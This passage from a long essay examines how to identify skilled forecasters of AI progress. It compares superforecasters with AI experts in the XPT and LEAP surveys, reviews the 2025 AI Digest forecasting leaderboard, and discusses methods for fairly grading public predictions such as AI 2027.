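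This is good evidence that the reward made people try harder or think more carefully, but much weaker evidence for the full method. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that participants predicted a separate panel of superforecasters instead of one another. Participants may have assumed that the superforecasters would be close to the truth, in which case both groups were trying to predict much the same thing. The experiment also tested how rewards affect accuracy, not whether the people with the best reciprocal scores are the best forecasters.

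In a second study, two teams of 12 strong forecasters used reciprocal scoring to estimate how many US deaths from COVID-19 various policies would prevent. Karger and colleagues consider the resulting policy ranking sound in hindsight. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using reciprocal scoring for long-range risks too. Lehmann, however, reviewed more than 25 ways to reward unverifiable answers, found the evidence sparse and weak, and doesn't yet recommend using them in policy or business. One of the better results he cites is from an experiment on low-probability events, in which proxy scoring improved accuracy about as much as the Brier score did.

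Helmer, Zhu and colleagues took another approach in *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters*. They asked samples of 1,010 and 42 people for their own forecast, then separately for what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. Those who predicted others' forecasts well also tended to make accurate forecasts of their own.

This method is fairer to people who disagree with the crowd. Farid can forecast 60%, correctly predict that the crowd will say 40%, and get full marks for predicting the crowd's answer. His score would show that he understands the majority's view, but not whether he is right to reject it.

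Participants could then revise their forecasts and choose the answer they thought was most accurate. Anyone who thinks a superforecaster's answer is better than their own has good reason to adopt it. Helmer and colleagues found that people who understood this and ranked their own forecast first tended to be more accurate.

### Signs in the forecasts themselves

Some forecasts are inconsistent with one another whatever happens. Suppose someone gives an AI system a 30% chance of winning a prize by the end of 2027 and a 20% chance of winning it by the end of 2028. The later date includes the earlier one, so its probability can't be lower. Probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes are also inconsistent if they add up to more than 100%. Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a measure of incoherence based on the distance to the nearest set of consistent forecasts. For the prize forecasts, the nearest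 consistent pair is 25% for both dates, and the distance is √(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.07.

Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho list consistency among the factors that predict accuracy. It is easy to check, and it suits AI questions well because many of them cover the same event with different deadlines. A platform that wants to measure consistency should not let its software enforce it. The Good Judgment Project's site forced probabilities to add up to 100%, so we can't tell from its data which forecasters would have managed this unaided. Forecasts can also be perfectly consistent but unrealistic, as when someone gives every AI milestone a 1% chance by every date.

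How people update their forecasts is also informative. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* compares several signs of skill using the Good Judgment Project's data. The correlations below are averages across three pairs of consecutive seasons, with 990 forecasters in total:

| Sign | Correlation with accuracy of one forecast | Correlation with a person's accuracy over a season |
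|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the previous season | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Smaller updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Better written reasons | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| More forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Longer explanations | 0.03 | 0.30 |

People who made many small updates were more accurate than those who made a few large ones, but part of this link comes from the scoring. The season score averages accuracy over days, which rewards people for keeping their forecasts current, and the researchers also adjusted it for the number of questions each person answered. Active people therefore had an advantage in both update frequency and measured accuracy.

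Small updates may be a less reliable sign of skill on AI questions. When a company releases a model that far exceeds the previous best score on a benchmark, a good forecaster may need to move from 20% to 90% in a day. A platform that rewarded small updates would penalise that forecaster and favour someone who reacted too slowly.

The figures for written reasons come from GPT-4o, an AI model that scored the explanations for 55,463 forecasts on 60 features of good or bad reasoning. The researchers combined these scores into one measure of quality. Good signs included concrete facts, attention to timing and an explanation that matched the stated probability. Bad signs included extreme confidence, gut feeling, oversimplification and looking only for evidence that supports the forecaster's view.

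The combined score was best at identifying weak forecasters. When the researchers sorted people into nine equal groups by the quality of their reasons, average accuracy rose by 0.24 standardised points from the lowest group to the third-lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third-highest to the highest. The method is therefore useful for cutting a long list of applicants but not for choosing among finalists.

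In the tournament's last season, other forecasters rated 5,190 explanations for usefulness. These human ratings had a correlation of only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the AI scores. The raters strongly preferred longer explanations, although length had almost no relation to a forecast's accuracy. LEAP's superforecasters write longer explanations than its domain experts, but that is at best a weak sign that they are more accurate.

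The comparison was not quite fair to the human readers because GPT-4o could see the forecaster's probability and check whether it fitted the explanation, while they could not. Results were more even on a later dataset of 24 questions that resolved in summer 2025, after GPT-4o's training data ended, so the model couldn't have known the outcomes. Human ratings predicted the accuracy of individual forecasts slightly better (0.19 against 0.16), while the AI scores predicted each person's overall accuracy better (0.46 against 0.33).

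Explanations may become less informative once forecasters know that a platform scores their explanations. Anyone can now ask an AI model to write a balanced explanation, with relevant statistics, for a forecast they made up. The tournament's explanations were written between 2011 and 2015, before AI models could do this.

### How much of this applies to AI questions

None of these studies tested its method on a set of AI questions. Their subjects and timescales were:

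| Evidence | Subjects | Time to resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tests | Economics, politics and entertainment | About a month |
| Proxy scores | Economics, politics and COVID-19 | Mostly up to three months |
| Reciprocal scoring experiment | COVID-19, weather and markets | Under four weeks |
| Updates and written reasons | Mainly geopolitics | Weeks or months |

Reasoning tests are the most likely to carry over to AI questions, because someone who misreads a figure like "9 in 100" will probably misjudge probabilities on any subject. Scores based on agreement with other people are the least likely to carry over, because they depend on the crowd being roughly right about AI.

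Researchers could check this fairly easily by giving the 17-minute set of reasoning tasks to people who are about to forecast the next year's benchmark scores and company revenue. As with any record on AI questions, they would need several years of results to tell skill from a general tendency to forecast high or low.

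## Checking whether general forecasting skill carries over to AI

Superforecasters earned their title by forecasting geopolitical events. One way to test whether their skill carries over to AI is to ask them and AI specialists the same questions, then compare both groups' forecasts with what happens. The Forecasting Research Institute has done this in a 2022 tournament and again in LEAP. In the tournament, AI progress surprised the superforecasters much more than it surprised the experts. In LEAP, the two groups have given similar forecasts, and both have usually underestimated AI progress.

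### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to 31 October 2022, ending a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters and half were domain experts. Its 172 questions covered threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and also explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

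By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts answering questions in their own field. Only 0.18 standard deviations separated the most accurate group from the least accurate, and the difference was not statistically significant. But on four AI outcomes, the two groups had given very different probabilities to what actually happened:

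| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Best score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

MATH is a set of competition maths problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY is a reading test on long passages. The experts' probabilities were about two and a half times as high on average, but they too put each of the four outcomes below 50%.

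The climate questions help explain how the two groups still tied. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The superforecasters expected less progress than the experts did on all six of these technology questions, which made them less accurate than the experts on AI but more accurate on climate technology.

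Many of the other resolved questions were about rare events that didn't happen or figures that change slowly, so anyone who expected little change did well on them. A forecaster can therefore have a good overall accuracy score despite a serious weakness on one subject.

### Who answers LEAP's questions

The institute plans to survey LEAP's panellists about once a month for at least three years, asking five or six questions each time. Murphy and colleagues count 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists among those who completed at least one of the first three surveys. About 1,400 members of the public also take part. When a question asks for a number, panellists usually give a middle estimate, a figure they think the result has a 25% chance of falling below, and one they think it has a 25% chance of exceeding.

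Each question comes with background and, where possible, a recent figure to start from. Experts earn about $167 a survey and superforecasters about $83, with extra prizes for accuracy based on proper scoring rules. Superforecasters spent a median of 90 minutes on each of the first three surveys, compared with 44 for experts.

The experts who took part differed somewhat from those the institute invited. Among participants, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about advanced AI, compared with 14% of invitees. 8% of participants worked at a top AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. The institute reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the main results barely changed. But reweighting can't correct the results if the lab employees who declined expected faster progress than those who accepted.

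The LEAP survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked what share of the panel would choose each as the best description of the world at the end of 2030. For "rapid", the experts' average answer was 23% and the superforecasters' was 14%. Murphy and colleagues' first write-up mistakenly presented the 23% as the chance of a rapid scenario, an error that *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* discusses. The two quantities can be far apart, because someone who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" is also certain that more of the panel will choose another description.

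### LEAP's forecasts against the results

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares several LEAP forecasts with what happened. He is a panel member himself and argued in early 2025 that there was a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, so he has some interest in showing that others were too cautious. But he also marks his own forecasts as too slow, and most of his comparisons use public benchmark scores and company revenue. The table combines his figures with the institute's:

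| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | Similar to experts | 27% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | Similar to experts | 38% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | Similar to experts | 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | Well below 23% | Well below 23% | At least 33% around the end of 2025 |
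| METR time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | – | $90 billion | – | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | Similar to experts | – | 5.7% |
| AI solves or helps to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | 10% | Similar to experts | Similar to experts | Solved in September 2026, but too late to count |

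The FrontierMath miss was small at first. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, and the typical expert had given a 25% chance to a score above 41.3%, so even a good forecaster should see a result like this fairly often. The forecast for the end of 2030 was much further off. The typical expert gave only a 25% chance to a score above 93%, and AI reached 94% more than four years early. Epoch AI had corrected errors in many of the problems in June 2026, so the later score may not be on quite the same test, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

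Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast scores on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the 2030 forecast by scoring 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

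This miss is less dramatic than it looks because the set had only 15 problems. According to a note below the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five. The best earlier models had solved only one each, but together they had solved three different problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems. Each correct answer adds almost seven points, and a record score is likely to include some luck. The forecasts were still too low, but the gap between 14% and 33% is about three problems.

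METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of software tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. In April 2026, when the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, LEAP asked experts to forecast it. Eighteen days later, with the survey still open, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert had expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, so more than four-fifths of the expected rise had already happened. In October, Todd thought his forecast of 6 hours was on track.

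In the same survey, superforecasters expected a model to manage eight-hour tasks sooner than experts did. Their median year was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Another survey asked when AI would beat superforecasters at forecasting. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects to calling superforecasters' answers "bullish". The leading models have probably matched superforecasters since then, judging by the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

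### A forecast that was right on paper

The Millennium Prize question shows how a forecaster can score well on a question while missing the development it was about. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, and the institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. A solution would therefore have had to appear by the end of 2025 to count by the end of 2027. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told the Forecasting Research Institute in an interview that this was why he gave a 2% chance of a problem counting as solved by the end of 2027.

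OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven, in September 2026. The 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve No, and Mayland will get an excellent Brier score of 0.0004. He deserves credit for reading the rules, but a policymaker won't be able to tell from his score whether he saw the breakthrough coming.

His forecast for the end of 2030 is a better test. He gave it 40%, about twice the group medians of 20.4% for experts and 20.5% for superforecasters. He had given weight to an early 2025 statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company was close to solving one of the problems. Even now a Yes by 2030 isn't certain, because the prize can be awarded years after a solution is published. The delay was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier.

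Other forecasters' error is harder to excuse, because they made their predictions later and about the event itself. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), but AI solved one within months.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI researchers have not done consistently better. AI Impacts surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences. Its 2016 survey asked them for the years by which AI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the forecasts after the release of ChatGPT and concluded that the researchers had got the overall pace about right. But they had expected AI to meet the survey's standards for folding laundry and playing the video game Angry Birds before it could write high-school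 essays, and by then it could only write the essays.

Todd reports that the more than 1,000 specialists in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI solved one less than two years after the survey, 28 years ahead of that date. This is only one milestone out of many, and Murphy and colleagues note that earlier surveys of this kind paid people the same whether or not they were accurate. But so large an error by specialists seems unlikely to come from a lack of technical knowledge.

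The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study of AI-enabled biological risk found a similar error in another field. The researchers asked specialists in biology and biosecurity, along with superforecasters, how AI might affect the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants expected that to happen after 2030, but the researchers had OpenAI's o3 tested and found that it had probably reached that level by April 2025. The risk estimates can't be checked in the same way, and misjudging when AI would reach that level doesn't make them wrong.

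### Where AI was slower than expected

Forecasters have also overestimated AI, though more often in public statements than in surveys. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous site AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five well-known predictions by September 2026 and graded four as misses: that radiologists would be obsolete, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, an Olympiad gold medal, came true. The tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general because the site chooses the most prominent predictions, which tend to be the boldest, and some of its grades are debatable. But it does show that AI as a whole has not moved "faster than everyone expected".

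Most forecasters, including Todd by his own account, also seem to have been right that AI would have little effect on total output and employment by 2026. Todd thinks his forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may prove too high. The forecasts that were too low were mainly about models' test performance and AI companies' revenue.

In its question about work hours, LEAP told panellists that generative AI assisted 2% of US work hours in September 2024, and they forecast 4% for 2025. The researchers who made the 2% estimate later revised their figures, and Murphy and colleagues now use 4.1% for November 2024. If the later 5.7% is on the same basis, the share grew by about 40%, while the panel had expected it to double. In that case, the panel underestimated the level of AI use but overestimated its growth, which the headline figures don't show.

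### Why the forecasts were too low

The work-hours question shows how much the starting figure matters. Out-of-date figures also affected the FrontierMath forecasts. Panellists saw a best score of 19%, from April 2025, and the median expert predicted a 12-point rise by the end of the year. In August, Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 29%. Adding 12 points to that gives 41%, almost exactly the final result. For METR's benchmark, the starting figure went out of date before the survey closed.

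However, old data are a weak excuse for low long-range forecasts. A ten-point error in the starting score can't explain why experts expected only 75% by the end of 2030. Experienced forecasters can also allow for the delay, knowing that AI companies often have better models than the ones they have released. One LEAP panellist noted in 2025 that existing models could perhaps already score well over 30% on FrontierMath with much more computing power.

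Todd blames part of his own error on reading benchmark scores as if progress were linear. If scores grow by a constant factor, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size of step as one from 10% to 20%. The best FrontierMath score went from 19% in April 2025 to 40.7% at the end of the year. Repeating that step over the next eight and a half months, in three different ways, gives different forecasts for September 2026:

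| Method | Forecast for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Add the same number of points | 62% |
| Add the same amount in log odds | 67% |
| Multiply by the same factor | 87% |
| Actual best score | 94% |

Multiplying comes closest, but it would soon have predicted a score above 100%. Extrapolating in log odds avoids that problem but does little better than a straight line. A forecaster in December 2025 would have had no strong reason to prefer the method that turned out best.

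Linear thinking doesn't explain the experts' original forecasts either, because they were below a straight-line projection. The best FrontierMath score had risen from about 1% in June 2024 to 19% in April 2025. At that pace it would have reached about 34% by the end of 2025 and 77% by the end of 2027. The experts' median forecasts were 31% and 55%, so they must have expected progress to slow. Some said so in their explanations. One wrote that the fastest progress was over and scores were reaching the flat part of an S-shaped curve. Others doubted that language models could ever do creative mathematics.

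AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. Todd says he often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. This is normally a sensible way to deal with two plausible trends, but the faster one continued.

Reliance on base rates is a more popular explanation. A base rate is how often something of the same kind has happened before, and superforecasters are known for starting with one. Mayland estimated that the seven Millennium problems had been around for about 100 years on average. Mathematicians had solved one of them, or one per 700 problem-years, which implies a chance of less than 5% that any of the remaining six would be solved between mid-2025 and the end of 2030. The panel's forecast of 20% was more than four times as high, so panellists evidently did adjust for AI, but not by enough. Mayland's own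 forecast was 40%.

A base rate drawn from human mathematicians is also the wrong starting point if machines will soon do the work. Starting from such base rates is probably the best explanation for the XPT gap, since it also fits the superforecasters' lower expectations for climate technology. It explains the LEAP forecasts less well, because experts without the superforecasters' training made nearly the same ones.

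Lack of knowledge about AI, as an explanation, has the same difficulty. In 2022, most people without a professional interest in AI had little experience of language models, and this probably made the superforecasters less accurate. LEAP's members of the public also forecast slower progress, which fits this explanation. But the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists rarely differed significantly from one another. If lack of technical knowledge were the main problem, the computer scientists' forecasts should have differed from the economists'.

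Some AI specialists have good records of forecasting AI capabilities. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, attributes this mainly to taking steady trends on logarithmic graphs seriously even when the results sounded like science fiction. A superforecaster could learn to do this without a computer science degree. Nardo adds that the same specialists have done worse on politics, the economy and culture, where such trends are harder to find.

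### One surprise or a recurring error

Alexander, who discussed the issue with people at the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. Statistics support this view, because forecasts on AI questions tend to be wrong together. The superforecasters' four XPT probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that is the chance of all four outcomes only if they were independent. If all four depended on one development, such as a better way to train models to reason, the chance could have been as high as 1 in 43, the probability of the least likely one.

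The same reasoning weakens the case for the experts. Their probabilities multiply to about 1 in 500, so if the four results were independent, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If a single development drove all four, the advantage falls to less than 4 to 1. That is modest evidence that domain experts understand AI better, and LEAP has added little to it because the two groups have seldom disagreed.

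In the forecasters' defense, LEAP's ranges were also wide enough that the FrontierMath score and the share of work hours for 2025 both fell inside the typical expert's middle range, near the top. Not every group guessed too low, either, since respondents to the separate 2025 survey were almost exactly right about FrontierMath.

Against this, Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI every year, although their methods work well in other fields. The XPT forecasts dated from 2022, and LEAP's came from several surveys in 2025 and 2026. If each of five rounds were equally likely to come out too high or too low, all five would be too low about 3% of the time. The true figure must be higher, because the rounds from 2025 onwards all belong to one period of fast progress. If we count those as a single round, only two rounds remain, and both would be too low 25% of the time by chance.

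What the forecasters knew weakens their defence more than the number of misses does. In September 2025 the institute reported that both XPT groups had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. LEAP's programming question went out two months later, and AI passed the experts' median forecast within weeks. Someone who has just learned that their forecasts run low should raise the next ones, whether the cause was bad luck or a bad method, unless they have good reason to expect a slowdown. The panel may have raised its forecasts, but not by enough.

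People now seem to be adjusting. Todd says he had corrected his two main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's long-run impact about twice as much as experts did. A group that is catching up after a run of low forecasts can overshoot if progress slows, so its next few results will be better evidence of its judgment than another year of low forecasts would be.

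In LEAP, experts and superforecasters clearly disagree about the share of US ride-hailing trips that self-driving cars will provide. That share was 0.27% at the end of 2024. The experts' median forecast is 7% for 2027 and 20% for 2030, while the superforecasters' is 2% and 8%. Mayland, who forecast 2.2% for 2027, compares AI to a battery that charges quickly but discharges slowly, because companies have to build the cars and satisfy regulators one city at a time. If he is right, superforecasters' caution may help them predict how fast people adopt AI, even though it hurt their forecasts on benchmarks.

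## Grading individuals who made public forecasts about AI

Many of the best-known forecasts about AI come from essays, interviews and social media posts, which no platform scores. Someone must grade them afterward to find out how reliable the forecasters have been. The grades depend on the grader's choices as well as the forecasters' accuracy, so the same forecasts can receive very different grades.

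### A grading procedure

A fair grade takes five steps:

1. Collect every forecast the person made in a given period, not only the famous ones.
2. Write down the exact wording and date of each.
3. Decide what would count as right before looking at what happened.
4. Score the forecasts.
5. Compare the scores with those of people who answered the same questions at about the same time.

The first step guards against selective memory. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) notes that people in a fast-moving field easily forget what they thought was impossible a few years earlier. Graders also leave things out. *How did Leopold do*, an evaluation of Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, at first gave little space to the US-China rivalry, which is central to the essay. The evaluators added a section on it after a reader objected.

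The date a forecast was made matters because forecasters change their minds, and an admirer or a critic could quote whichever version suits them. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, forecasts when an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than its AI ones. His median date for this milestone moved later during 2025, then went from late 2029 back to mid-2028 in three months, according to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026).

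Criteria for a correct prediction are harder to set in advance for an essay than for a survey question. *Situational Awareness a Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), another grading of Aschenbrenner's essay, marks three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict, so readers can check later whether the grading standard has changed.

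### The 2025 survey

AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran the survey of forecasts for 2025 described earlier. It made grading much easier by asking everyone the same questions, and it collected answers from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, as Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, explain. Epoch AI reports the results:

| Question | Value when asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
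|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the top US problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |
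| OpenAI raises its cybersecurity risk rating | Low | 60% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its model autonomy rating | Low | 65% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Medium | 30% | Yes |
| OpenAI raises its persuasion rating | Medium | 40% | Annulled |

On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution.

The benchmark medians were mostly close, but the almost perfect median for FrontierMath was partly luck. On 20 December, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high afterwards. These errors offset each other in the overall median.

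Among the benchmarks, the forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores on it, since these could bring more scrutiny. On the three risk ratings that counted, the median forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time.

Respondents could also give ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Across the seven numeric questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it, so as a group respondents were only slightly overconfident. The exception was revenue, where 58% of the ranges contained the answer.

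Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project chose the scoring method. Scores ran from about −6 to 2, with higher scores better. On the benchmark questions, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 averaged −0.01, and those who expected it later averaged +0.06. If the two groups were equally good at forecasting, chance would produce a gap at least that large 39% of the time.

### Where well-known forecasters finished

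Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, came third. Peter Wildeford, the Metaculus Pro, came 14th. The AI Futures Project gives the places of three of its staff on a leaderboard of 413:

| Forecaster | Overall | Among people who answered at the same stage |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas Vollmer | 10th | 8th of 275 after o3 |
| Thomas Larsen | 16th | 14th of 275 after o3 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 41st | 8th of 138 before o3 |

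A few weeks' difference in when people answered can affect their ranking. The top 41 included 12% of the people who answered after o3 was announced (33 people) and 6% of those who answered before (eight people). Kokotajlo's 41st place therefore understates how well he did. Cotra's third place is also more impressive than it looks, because she answered on 13 December, a week before the announcement.

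Luck has a large influence at the top of any leaderboard, and this one counted only ten questions. But all three AI Futures Project staff finished in the top tenth. For three average forecasters, the chance of that would be 1 in 1,000 if their opinions were unrelated, and as high as 1 in 10 if they always agreed. The chance for colleagues is somewhere in between, so the result is moderate evidence of skill, though it excludes any staff who did not agree to share their names.

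Matthews, in *The AI people have been right a lot*, calls Cotra's and Wildeford's forecasts for 2025 "very, very accurate", but Cotra judges her own more harshly. She writes in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence that she was too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath and "completely bombed" the revenue question, with a forecast of about $17 billion. Both accounts can be right, because a high rank only requires smaller errors than other people's. Cotra's revenue forecast was far too low, but it was slightly closer than the survey's median of $16 billion and the $16.3 billion given by eight forecasters on Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*.

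The organisers also contributed to the miss. They based their starting figure on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. Cotra thinks she multiplied the starting figure by her expected growth rate. Applying the same multiple to $6.4 billion would have given about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer.

The 2026 survey closed to entries on 25 January 2026, and its questions cover the whole year, so the leaderboard can't be complete until 2027.

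### Annulled questions and disputed answers

In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues announced that the question on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk would resolve as Ambiguous, because OpenAI had started to track that risk differently. The final results count it as Yes. The change worsened the medians' average Brier score on the risk ratings from 0.14 to 0.26 and rewarded anyone who had given a high probability. Either ruling is defensible, because OpenAI raised its biological rating to High, but under a new framework. However, the ruling changed after people could see whom it would help. A grader in this position can publish the scores under both rulings.

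Annulling a question can also remove a forecaster's worst prediction from their record. When OpenAI dropped its persuasion category, anyone who had been 95% sure that the company would raise its persuasion rating, or 95% sure that it wouldn't, received no score for that forecast.

Smaller decisions also affect scores. The organisers refused to count o3's 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because, by their account, the model had five attempts at each problem and engineers don't normally get to check their attempts against the answers. For OSWorld, the final score rose from 66.3% to 72.6% after Epoch AI published its analysis, so a forecast of 66% went from almost exactly right to nearly seven points too low.

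Forecasts about tasks are disputed more often than forecasts about scores. In January 2026, Cotra listed five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of completing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. One of the harder tasks was to write, from scratch, a paper publishable in a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open questions, but several people told her that it couldn't explain the results well enough to write the paper. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she calls the case ambiguous but says the forecast has been "beaten in spirit".

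If AI manages all five easier tasks and none of the harder ones, Cotra's Brier score will average 0.04. If the paper is also ruled a success, her average will rise to 0.10. Cotra says she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI too. A record of only clearly worded forecasts may therefore exaggerate how fast AI is improving at other tasks.

### Late forecasts

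A forecast that misses its deadline can still be more useful than one that was technically right. In 2024 Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of dated claims, marks this as false. An OpenAI system solved one of the problems in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline. The median forecast among AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 was about 2054.

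| | Hit-or-miss rule for 2025 | Distance from the actual date |
|---|---|---|
| McLau | Wrong | About 9 months too early |
| AI researchers | Right | About 28 years too late |

Grading a forecast as a hit or a miss is useful to someone who had to act by the end of 2025, but measuring how far off it was is more useful to almost anyone planning further ahead. If the forecaster gave a probability, a miss is also less severe than "wrong" suggests, since a 60% forecast that fails gets a Brier score of 0.36.

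A grader can't calculate a forecast's lateness until the event happens, so they have to record unfulfilled forecasts as "at least a year late" instead of leaving them out. Measuring lateness can also be too generous to a person who says every year that something will happen next year, because they will eventually be only a few months off. Grading all of their forecasts, starting with the first, corrects for this.

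Another option is to compare speeds. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, use a multiplier in which 1 means that progress is on schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted. For a dated event, a simple version is:

Pace = time the forecast allowed / time it actually took

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI automates its own development and becomes superhuman within a few years. Published on 3 April 2025, it predicted that AI would score 65% on the OSWorld benchmark by August. *Checking in on AI-2027* reports that one model reached 62% on 29 September and that a system built on another reached 70% on 3 October. The forecast allowed about 150 days and the result took 183, so its pace (time allowed divided by time taken) was 0.82. The scenario also predicted that leading AI companies would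 reach valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI did so in October, about four months late, but the forecast had allowed less than three months, so its pace was below 0.5.

### A most likely scenario is not a median forecast

Critics often read *AI 2027* as a claim that superhuman AI would arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that 2027 was their modal year, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were later. The two differ when a forecaster thinks that an event could come soon but could also take much longer. For example, someone might believe:

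| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 9% | 65% |
| Later or never | 35% | – |

A forecaster may think 2027 is the most likely year for an event but have a median of 2029, the first year by which they think the event is more likely than not to have happened. If they give it a 28% chance of happening by the end of 2027 and it doesn't, their Brier score is 0.08. A critic who treats their 2027 scenario as a certain prediction that the event would happen by then would give them a 1.

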